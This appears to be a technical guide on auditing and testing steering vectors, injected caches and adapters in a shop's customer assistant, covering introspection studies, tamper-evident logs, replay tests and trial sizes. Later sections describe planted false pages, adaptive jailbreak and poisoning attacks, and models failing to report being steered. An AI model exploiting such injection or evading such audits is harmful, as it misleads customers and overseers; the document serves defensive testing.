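If a model answers "No" when asked whether it was steered, that is weak evidence that nobody steered it. At half the injection strength, Gemma detected only 10.8% of injections. Removing its refusal direction raised this to 63.8%, with false alarms in 7.3% of clean trials. A vector that makes an assistant refuse more often might therefore also make it less likely to report steering, although the study did not test this.

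Cached states give similarly uneven results. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it computed the cache for the first turn of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. The probability of "Yes" was 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without. When they added a document explaining how a model might detect such a change, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An auditor could therefore ask two models the same question and get opposite results. Qwen also did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the change as fine-tuning, so an auditor could not use its answers to decide whether to look for a cache or an adapter.

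### What the reports track

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that a model that reports an injection may have noticed only that something is odd. In the usual experiment, only the trials with an injection are odd, so accuracy can't show whether the model detected the injection itself. They added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but they left its activations unchanged.

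When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often answered "injection" on trials where the prompt had been manipulated. When they could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama performed near chance and favoured "injection", while Qwen favoured "nothing". An auditor needs to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. If an assistant keeps recommending one brand of kettle, the auditor could read a prompt instruction in the log, but not a steering vector.

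An even simpler explanation is enough for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made it more likely to answer "Yes" in general, even when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. This can't fully explain Gemma3-27B's reports. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* steered that model in each direction between pairs of easily detected concepts. Both directions triggered a report in 23.3% of pairs, but a single "Yes" direction could explain only one of the two reports.

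Singh and colleagues argue that higher accuracy would not show that a model monitors its own states in any rich sense, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a state grew too large could also be accurate. They ask for tests in which the competing explanations predict different answers, and for evidence of a separate mechanism that represents the model's own states.

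*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can locate an injected concept. The researchers kept the text fixed, injected a concept at one of ten positions and asked the model which one. Gemma-3-12B chose correctly in 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing, and answered "none" in 88% of trials without an injection. The study used only the 300 concepts that each model located best. Writing the concept's name at the position, with no injection, did not produce the same reports, but a single word in a list is a milder manipulation than telling the model it is obsessed with the concept. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped to select the position.

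The altered position may also be easier to find than it seems. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal representation of one of nine sentences. The fully pretrained model identified the sentence 89.6% of the time, and a linear classifier using its activations did so 99.1% of the time. The classifier scored 37.2% even on a network with random weights, compared with 11.1% by chance, so the architecture alone makes some detection possible. The model's own accuracy fell to 37.7% when the researchers injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

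An auditor who can read activations would do better to train a classifier on them than to ask the model whether an intervention occurred. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models, and none reported interventions more accurately than chance. Linear classifiers on the same activations were right 75.0% of the time in one model and 95.8% in another.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* that ordinary training can teach a model to base its reports about an internal state on signals that merely correlate with that state. Training on states that the researchers have deliberately changed reduces this problem. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) tests whether a report and the behaviour it describes share a cause inside the model. So far, the method can distinguish groups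 of models but cannot judge a single one.

A decisive test for auditing could be narrower than one for introspection. It would inject items made from documents, pair them with prompts that change the answer in the same way, and include vectors made by methods not used in training. It would also block the internal trace of the injection and check that the model stops reporting it. A model that passed would be useful to an auditor even if it failed Singh and colleagues' stricter standard for introspection.

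### Recovering a source from activations

An auditor with access to the model's internals could try to work back from the stored numbers to the document. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts produce different internal states in a transformer, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that this kind of recovery needs the state at every token position.

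A full cache comes closest to the case the proof covers, because it holds keys and values for every token at every layer. The original text may well be recoverable from it, which would make a cached customer history as sensitive as the transcript. The proof does not apply to steering vectors, compressed tokens or adapters, because they do not keep a state for every position.

Another approach starts with the answer and ranks the documents that might have supplied it. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested a method called STEERFUSE, which scores each document by the direction it induces in the model's activations:

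1. **Read each document.** The system runs the document D through the model and averages the states at a chosen layer to get a direction, v_D. It stores these directions in advance.
2. **Represent the answer.** The output layer has one row of weights, W, for each token in the vocabulary. The system adds up the rows for the tokens in the answer to get g.
3. **Compare.** The document's activation score is cos(g, v_D).
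4. **Combine.** The system merges this score with an ordinary text-similarity score.

The comparison approximates an experiment that would take much more computation. In that experiment, the researchers would mix v_D into the state h at each answer token and measure whether the answer became more probable. For a small mixing strength α, the gain in log-probability is about:

gain ≈ α Σᵢ gᵢ · (v_D − hᵢ)

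Here gᵢ measures how sensitive the i-th answer token is to a change in the state. The part containing hᵢ is the same for every document, so only the product of Σᵢ gᵢ and v_D affects the ranking. At the last layer, gᵢ is the row for the answer token minus the average of all rows, weighted by the model's predictions. STEERFUSE leaves out that average to save computation.

Suppose g = (0, 1) for the answer "30 days", the returns page has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the delivery page has (0.8, 0.6). Their scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the returns page ranks first.

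Li and colleagues wrote 3,537 articles about invented subjects and trained nine models on them, so that they would know the true source of each answer. Their candidate documents included decoys on the same subject with the crucial facts removed or changed. The table shows the percentage of the time that a correct source was among the top ten. The last column gives the results for a separate ranker that they trained on examples of answers and their sources.

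| Form of the question | Best text search | STEERFUSE | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by filler | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

STEERFUSE beat the best text search by five points on average, but little of that gain came from activations. The combination scored only 2.0 points higher than the better of its two parts, and text similarity accounted for about 96% of the improvement from combining them. The main exception was questions with swapped words, where activations added about 7.5 points.

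These models had learned the articles through training, so the results apply most directly to knowledge in the weights and do not cover caches or vectors inserted for a single answer. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused the answer. If the shop's log lists three loaded items, the auditor can test each one by removing it, which is more direct than ranking thousands of documents.

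### What a log can prove

Commercial services already log part of what an auditor needs. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor or control deployed models. Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI all offered some record of retrieved sources and citations, but none made it tamper-evident, meaning that later changes could be detected. The review considered twelve combinations of an adversary's role and capability, and did not rate this kind of logging adequate against any of them.

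A hash chain is the usual way to make a log tamper-evident. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which each log entry's hash covers the hash before it, as with prompt blocks in prefix reuse. If the shop changes "14 days" to "30 days" in entry 500, that entry no longer matches its hash, and a program that recomputes the chain reports it as the first mismatch.

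The shop could still rewrite entry 500 and recompute every later hash. It could also delete the last ten of 1,000 entries, because the first 990 would still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for biosecurity screening, notes that such changes can be detected only if someone else holds the latest hash and the number of entries. The shop could send both to the auditor every night, though it could still alter entries made since the last report.

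A chain also can't reveal an event that the shop never recorded. *Aegon* (2026) proposes signed entries for fetching a page, splitting it into chunks, embedding them, retrieving one and citing it, but acknowledges that a dishonest platform can leave entries out. Giving each customer a receipt containing the hash of the log entry for her answer would partly solve this. If she complained and the log had no entry matching her receipt, the auditor would know one was missing.

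An intact chain, like a signature on a cache, shows only that nobody edited the record afterwards. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a paper on records of reinforcement learning, adds that a successful replay shows that the recorded steps can produce the recorded result, but not that the result originally came from them.

### A record for one injected answer

*Aegon*'s events end with readable chunks and citations, so they don't cover how a page is converted into internal state. For the returns policy, the shop could add the following record for each answer. The values are illustrative.

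| Field | Example | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Hash and version date of the returns page | Which wording the shop converted |
| Converter | Program, version and settings | Whether the same conversion gives the same item |
| Stored item | Hash of the vector, cache or adapter file | Whether the file has changed |
| Place and strength | Layers 18 to 20, α = 1 | Where and how strongly the system injected it |
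| Gate | Score 0.96, threshold 0.90 | Why the system loaded it |
| Model | Hash of the weights, numerical precision, software version | Whether the replay uses the same model |
| Other input | System prompt, conversation, other loaded items | What else could have shaped the answer |
| Output | Reply, sampling settings, random seed | Whether the replay matches |

The system should write an entry even when the gate blocks an injection. An entry showing a score of 0.88 against a threshold of 0.90 would explain why the assistant fell back on "14 days". Without it, an auditor would see only that the shop had a correct item in its store.

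The shop also has to keep the page and the stored item, because a hash can identify a file but can't be used to recreate it. Rebuilding the item later may not give exactly the same numbers. In some of Rubin and colleagues' repeat runs, the activations differed from the saved ones by more than the allowed amount, and the results depended on which attention implementation the software used.

### Replaying the answer without the item

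A full record lets the auditor extend the test of asking again with the gate closed. The auditor first reruns the question using everything in the record. If this doesn't reproduce the original reply, some part of the set-up is different, and later comparisons would be unreliable. The auditor then repeats the run without the injected item, changing nothing else. A third run uses an unrelated item of the same size and strength, to check whether any injection would have changed the answer.

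| With the item | Without it | With an unrelated item | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 14 days | 14 days | The item's content changed the answer |
| 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | The model could answer without the item, which may still have contributed |
| 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | The item had no visible effect, or came from the old page and agreed with the model |
| 14 days | 30 days | 30 days | The item caused the mistake, perhaps because the shop made it from the old page |
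| 30 days | 14 days | 30 days | The push itself may have changed the answer, whatever its content |

In the third and fourth cases, the document hash would show whether the shop had converted the wrong page. If it had converted the right one, the auditor could make a fresh item from that page and replay the question with it. A different answer would suggest that the stored item contained something else, such as another customer's text from a reused cache.

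*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a similar design to study steering. The model always chose its most probable next token, so only the vector's strength could change the output. A run at α = 0 was the control and revealed any drift between the researchers' copy of the model and the live service.

If the shop's assistant samples its replies at random, one pair of runs is not enough. Suppose the auditor runs each version 100 times and gets "30 days" in 92 replies with the item and 8 without it. The difference is 84 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points.

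In a longer conversation, the auditor also has to remove the item from the earlier turns and regenerate the replies. Otherwise, the model may read "30 days" in its own previous reply and repeat it, which would make the item look unnecessary. If several items contain the same fact, the auditor has to remove them in combination. Testing every combination of n items takes 2ⁿ runs, or eight for three items and 1,024 for ten.

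An outside auditor also has to trust whoever runs the replay. It is safest for the auditor to run it on a separate copy of the model, which is easier with open weights. Special hardware can attest which program and model it is running, but Ansari found that none of the four vendors offered this through its model interface. Certificates that link each output to its exact input and model still need research.

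### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires record-keeping only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how they work and identify risks. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. A shop's returns assistant would not normally be covered.

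For most high-risk systems, the Act specifies what the log must make possible instead of listing technical fields. It does not mention steering vectors, caches or adapters, and it has no explicit rule about injected states. If a bank injected a customer's history into a model that assessed her credit, that history could change the decision. Under an interpretation based on the Act's purpose, a log that omitted the history would probably fail to make the decision traceable.

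When the Act was adopted in 2024, its logging duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. Operators should therefore check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

The Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models does not fill the gap. According to Ansari, it depends on the computation used in training and imposes no obligations on what happens when a model answers a question. Loading an adapter for one customer's question would not trigger the threshold.

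Data-protection law may apply to some stored states that the logging duty does not cover. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people in any format. A cache made from a customer's conversations would probably count as personal data, especially if someone could recover the text. The replay log would count too if it contained her messages, so the shop would have to limit who can read the log and how long it is kept.

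## Testing the pipeline before use

Before any customer uses the assistant, the shop can run several hundred questions with and without their stored items and compare the answers. An auditor investigating a customer's complaint makes the same comparison for a single answer.

### Four versions of every question

The plan is to ask each question four times, with the same model, wording and settings. The scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

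| Arm | What the model receives | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No source | The question alone | 20% |
| Text | The question and the page, pasted into the prompt | 95% |
| Right item | The question, and a cache, adapter or vector made from that page | 80% |
| Wrong item | The question, and an item made from a different page | 45% |

The right item beats no source by 60 points, but this gain has two parts:

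right − none = (right − wrong) + (wrong − none)

60 = 35 + 25

Only 35 points depend on what the returns page contains. The other 25 come from attaching any item at all, perhaps because an adapter makes the model answer in the expected form. Converting the page accounts for the 15-point gap between the text and the right item. *Draft-KV* (2026) uses similar comparisons to test caches that one model passes to another.

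Real systems show the same split. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) studied caches passed between two copies of Qwen3-4B. The cache raised the score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 15.00 points. A cache from a different problem still raised it by 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points came from having the right content.

The wrong items should resemble the right ones in everything except content. *LatBridge* (2026) takes replacements from the same type of task, matches their length and rescales their numbers to a similar size. The shop could simply swap items between questions, since the delivery page's cache is right for one question and wrong for another. It should check that the wrong page doesn't also contain the answer.

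The right item needs two test runs. In the first, the tester attaches it by hand, and in the second, the search and the gate choose it. A tester who did only the second run and saw it fail would not know whether to repair the gate or the item. *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory* (2026) found that adapters held knowledge specific to their subject, but that the question alone was not enough to retrieve it.

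### The audit of relayed caches

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, August 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind so far. It examines LatentMAS, a system in which one model reads an input and passes its cache to a second model, which answers.

One test used information that the second model could get only from the first. The first model read four pairs of random seven-letter strings, and the second was given one string and had to choose its partner from four options. Another test used MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that the second model could often answer alone. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly.

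| What the second model received | Made-up facts | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| The right cache | 100 | 75.2 |
| The cache from a different question | 11.1 | 74.8 |
| A cache of similar facts that could not answer the question | 24.3 | n/a |
| A cache with every number set to zero | 1.8 | 60.5 |
| The facts as text | 100 | n/a |

On the made-up facts, performance depended entirely on having the right cache. On MedQA, almost none of the cache's benefit came from matching it to the question. Using a cache from the wrong question lowered the score by only 0.4 points, while setting the cache to zero lowered it by 14.7 points. The zeroing test alone would have looked like strong evidence that the cache carried useful information.

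The true difference could also be larger than the observed 0.4 points if the test was too small to detect it. Cheng and colleagues therefore set a margin of 2.8 points in advance, equal to the gain that LatentMAS's developers had reported. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.34 to 2.14, entirely inside the margin. A team needs this kind of test to show that two arms perform equally well, because failing to find a difference is weaker evidence.

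The wrong cache did worse than guessing on the made-up facts because the model used it, and about 64% of the model's answers matched the answer to the other question. Subtracting the wrong-item score therefore overstates the value of the right content, here by about 13 points compared with the neutral cache. In the shop's case, the model could answer a question about returns with the "5 days" promised on a delivery page, so the plan also needs the arm with no source.

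Cheng and colleagues tested two other systems on the made-up facts. KVComm, which passes on only some layers of the cache, scored 31.6% with the right cache and 22.6% with the wrong one. C2C, which translates one model's cache for a different model, scored 23.0% and 22.7%. With a zeroed cache, C2C scored 6.0%, so a tester who compared the right cache only with zeros would have attributed a 17-point gain to communication, even though the wrong cache produced almost the same gain.

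These caches came from other models' working, not from a document store. The version closest to the shop's case hid the made-up facts in four-sentence paragraphs. Qwen3-8B answered every question correctly when given the right cache, and 5.9% correctly when given the wrong one. The paragraphs followed a fixed pattern, so a real returns page with exceptions could be harder.

As with value substitution, the shop should test with values that the model can't know or guess, such as a 37-day limit in a test copy of the policy.

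### An adapter can help without holding the document

The wrong-item arm matters even more when the system supplies both an adapter and the text. In *Mostly Reading*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter for each of 150 Wikipedia articles on Llama-3.1-8B. With the article in the prompt, adding its own adapter raised the model's F1 from 0.504 to 0.822. In a test on larger collections, also with the article in the prompt, an adapter made from a random other article gave 82% of the gain from the article's own adapter.

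They then removed the article and asked the model to fill in blanks in sentences about it. The article's own adapter raised recall by 0.094 over the plain model, so some content reached the weights. The random adapter gave 2% of that gain, which they could not distinguish from zero. Most of the improvement when the article was present had come from a general skill at extracting answers that every adapter shared.

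This weakens the earlier case for combining text with adapters. Tang and colleagues attributed most of the combination's advantage to the documents, but they compared it with one general adapter trained on mixed examples, not with adapters made from other documents. A team considering the combination should also test text with the right adapter and text with a wrong one.

Pulici and colleagues also report four errors that produced results that looked clean but were wrong. A default limit on training length reversed one comparison, and a scaling mistake made merging look worse than it was. They also left a penalty on repeated words in the evaluation code and evaluated the adapters at a different numerical precision from the one used in training. A few checks would catch many such errors. Injecting at zero strength should reproduce the answers the model gives without the source, and the model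 should score close to 100% on easy questions when the source text is pasted into its prompt.

### Is a steering effect specific to its target?

A steering vector has no document to swap, so its wrong items are other directions. They need comparable strengths, since any vector changes the output if the system pushes hard enough. In SteerCheck, Luo and colleagues set each strength by its effect on neutral prompts:

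κ = average of KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_steered(· | x) )

Here x is a neutral prompt, and κ is the average change in the model's predictions over the next 16 tokens. They adjusted α for each direction until κ was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change.

Their main test used a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic. The vector had a larger effect than any of the 320 random directions. But at equal κ, random directions had on average 26.5% of its effect, and directions that only loosely resembled it (a cosine of about 0.3) had 73%.

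In a stricter comparison, Luo and colleagues rebuilt the vector from the same pairs of texts after randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as positive. Four of the 320 rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the original, so the original failed the threshold they had fixed in advance. However, this failure is hard to interpret because many of the rebuilt vectors were similar to the original, and a quarter had a cosine above 0.5 with it.

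A simpler check, which may be more useful to the shop, is to test the vector on a customer who correctly says "I have 30 days, don't I?" as well as one who says 60. Luo and colleagues made this kind of comparison with two models and two ways of scoring, using the same facts when the user was wrong and when the user was right. Steering improved the scores in all four combinations when the user was wrong but lowered them in three when the user was right, so a vector like that may just make the model disagree.

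The check needs a reliable grader. Luo and colleagues had required their automatic grader to score 0.80 on a measure of agreement, but it scored 0.562, so they treated its results as descriptive only. When three people rated the replies, DeepSeek-V2-Lite corrected mistaken users 17 percentage points more often with steering than without, while Qwen3-14B showed no clear improvement.

### What steering damages

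In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues released SteerScope, a test suite described in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. It scores how well steering works and measures eleven possible side effects, including lower fluency, worse mathematics, social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They tested 23 methods on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Any activation-steering method that expressed the target concept more strongly than a purpose-written prompt also did more damage overall. A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the 9B model's concept-expression score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but it worsened the eleven measures of damage by an average of 12% of their range. The ranking depends on how much each kind of damage matters, but prompting kept its position in more than 99% of a million random weightings, and in 92% when the weights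 favoured only a few measures.

A pipeline that serves users in several languages needs testing in each of them, because the side effects can be worse outside English. On the 2B model in English, the ordinary difference of means raised concept expression by 0.31 but lowered relevance to the user's request by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. In four other languages, the gain was the same, but relevance fell by 0.61 and fluency by 0.58. Prompting did better in English, raising concept expression by 0.96 while lowering relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01.

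An average can also hide a poor result on the measure that matters most. On the 9B model, the methods' rankings on false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with their rankings on most other measures, so the shop should set a separate limit for refusals. The suite tested concepts such as topics and styles on two older models from one family, so its results are better evidence about steering tone than about injecting documents.

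### Predicting whether steering will work

Much of the testing goes into finding a layer and a strength. A measure called d′ can shorten the search by showing how well the two sets of training texts separate along the steering vector:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

Suppose the two sets have averages of 1 and −1. If each set has a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 2/0.5 = 4 and the sets barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 2/2 = 1 and many examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint.

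Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose layers for five behaviours on three models. A full search of 22 layers at five strengths each took 110 runs. Trying only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the best possible gain on multiple-choice questions. For free text, the medians were 90% to 100%.

Separation also helps identify vectors that are unlikely to work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a correlation of 0.76 between a similar measure and the effect of steering, across six models and 38 datasets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that d′ was also related to the share of inputs that steering pushed the wrong way. Both results are correlations, and Bhattarai and Alhanai used only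 multiple-choice questions.

Predicting the outcome for one customer's question is harder. Hundia and colleagues could predict it from a single activation on some multiple-choice sets, but the method was inconsistent on free text. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (*When is Your LLM Steerable?*, 2026) had more success by comparing steered and unsteered states over the first few generated tokens. Their classifier labels each steering attempt as too weak, successful or too strong. On difference-of-means vectors, it had a macro-F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of about 0.8 for concepts from its training and about 0.7 for new ones.

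It correctly flagged 87% to 93% of the attempts that were too strong, but labelled 20% to 37% of the successful ones as too weak. An assistant could use it to stop a reply that is about to become incoherent and start again without the vector, although Fan and colleagues used it only to search for a good strength. It does not remove the need for testing, because it checks whether a reply is coherent and shows the concept, not whether the reply is true.

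### Six things to measure

The four arms provide the comparisons, and the shop then needs questions that cover each way the system could fail.

| Measure | What to run | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct use | Questions that need the page, including its exceptions | Right answers in each arm |
| Leakage | Unrelated questions, with the gate working normally and forced open | Replies that change or contain the item's figures |
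| Conflict | Current and outdated pages that contradict the model | How often the model follows each kind |
| Planted document | A false page, added where an outsider could add one | Whether the system converts it, repeats it, and still repeats it after deletion |
| Refusals | Harmful and harmless requests, with and without jailbreaks | Changes in both directions |
| Log and replay | Logged answers, repeated with and without the item | Replays that match the log, and items whose removal changes the answer |

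The leakage questions should include some closely related to the stored content, such as questions about delivery times, as well as unrelated requests for poems and recipes. A store holding one item will leak less than a full one, so the test should use the store at its planned size. For steering vectors, the refusal test can reuse the prompts from the procedure for checking third-party vectors.

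The planted-document test should start at the web page or review form, since putting the false page straight into the store skips the filters. The shop could also check whether a stored cache still matches its page. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes a detector for caches in which someone has changed a single fact. It caught 93.1% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5.07% of the unchanged caches. The study used synthetic messages, and the detector trained on 8,000 groups of them, so it would probably need retraining for a shop's pages.

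A replay is a fair test only if it restores the original conditions. For a saved cache, *KV-LTM* requires the same preceding text, weights, token positions, attention masks and numerical settings, and no conversion or compression since the model wrote the cache. Compression can also affect safety. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which storing a cache at lower precision changed the model's refusals even though perplexity hardly changed. The survey suggests comparing the model's behaviour after a reload with its behaviour on a full-precision copy. The shop should run its refusal test on caches it has saved and reloaded in the format it will use.

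### How many trials

Some failures are serious enough that the shop hopes to see none, such as one customer's details in another's answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost 1% (p = 0.0099 for n = 300), or about 100 failures in 10,000 conversations. One failure in 300 trials raises this upper bound to about 1.6%.

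Comparing two arms takes more trials. Suppose the text arm fails on 5% of questions and the shop wants to notice if the injected arm fails on 10%. The usual formula for the number of trials in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. With these rates:

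n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

Four arms would need about 1,720 replies. With 300 per arm, the chance of detecting the difference falls to about 65%. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 1% versus 2%, takes about 2,300 trials per arm.

The shop may need fewer questions if it asks the same ones in every arm, because it can then compare the answers question by question. If the results differ between the two arms on only 8% of questions, about 250 questions are enough to detect the same five-point difference.

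Asking several questions about the same page raises the required number of trials again, because their results are correlated. If the conversion lost the sale exception, for example, every question about that exception will fail. For m questions per page whose results have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With three questions per page and a correlation of 0.3, the 430 trials become about 690. It is better to test many pages with a few questions each.

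### Deciding whether to release

The shop should write down its limits before it sees any results. Otherwise, it will be tempted to explain away a bad one.

The first reason to stop the release is a disagreement between the log and the replay, because it casts doubt on every other measurement. The shop should also stop if one customer's information reaches another, if a planted page still affects answers after staff have deleted it, or if compliance with harmful requests rises by more than the limit. A test too small to rule out such a rise doesn't count as a pass. In each case, the team has to find and fix the cause, then rerun the whole plan, since changing the gate's threshold, for example, can fix leakage but reduce correct use.

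Other results are reasons to choose text retrieval. The clearest is that injecting the right item gives no better answers than injecting a wrong one on questions that need the page. Text is also the better choice if injection loses exceptions that pasting the page preserves, or if it works well only when the page is also in the prompt. For a friendly tone or a fixed format, the shop should compare the vector with a written instruction and keep the instruction unless the vector is clearly better. For a page as short as the returns policy, the shop should choose text even if both methods perform equally well.

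A system can fail the conflict test in two ways. If current pages don't affect its answers, the injection is too weak or the route is unsuitable. If its answers follow outdated pages as often as current ones, the injection works, but the shop has to fix its page dates and its gate.

### Attackers who adapt

All these sample sizes are valid only if future questions resemble the test questions, but an attacker looks for questions that don't. Suppose one request in 1,000 makes the assistant fail. A test of 300 random requests would miss the problem 74% of the time, but even an attacker who sent 3,000 random requests would have a 95% chance of finding it.

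Real attackers learn from the replies, so they do better than a fixed list of harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues therefore tested steered models on both a fixed list and the automated jailbreaks described earlier. The shop should run both tests, and give the automated attack the same number of attempts against the assistant with and without injection. The comparison would show whether injection makes that attack easier, but another attack, or the same one with more attempts, could still succeed more often.

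Passing a test with one planted false page shows only that the defences stopped that page. An attacker can keep revising a planted page in response to the assistant's replies, as in the InceptionRAG attack. If the live service limits how many questions a visitor can ask, the test should use the same limit, and the shop should repeat the test whenever the limit changes.
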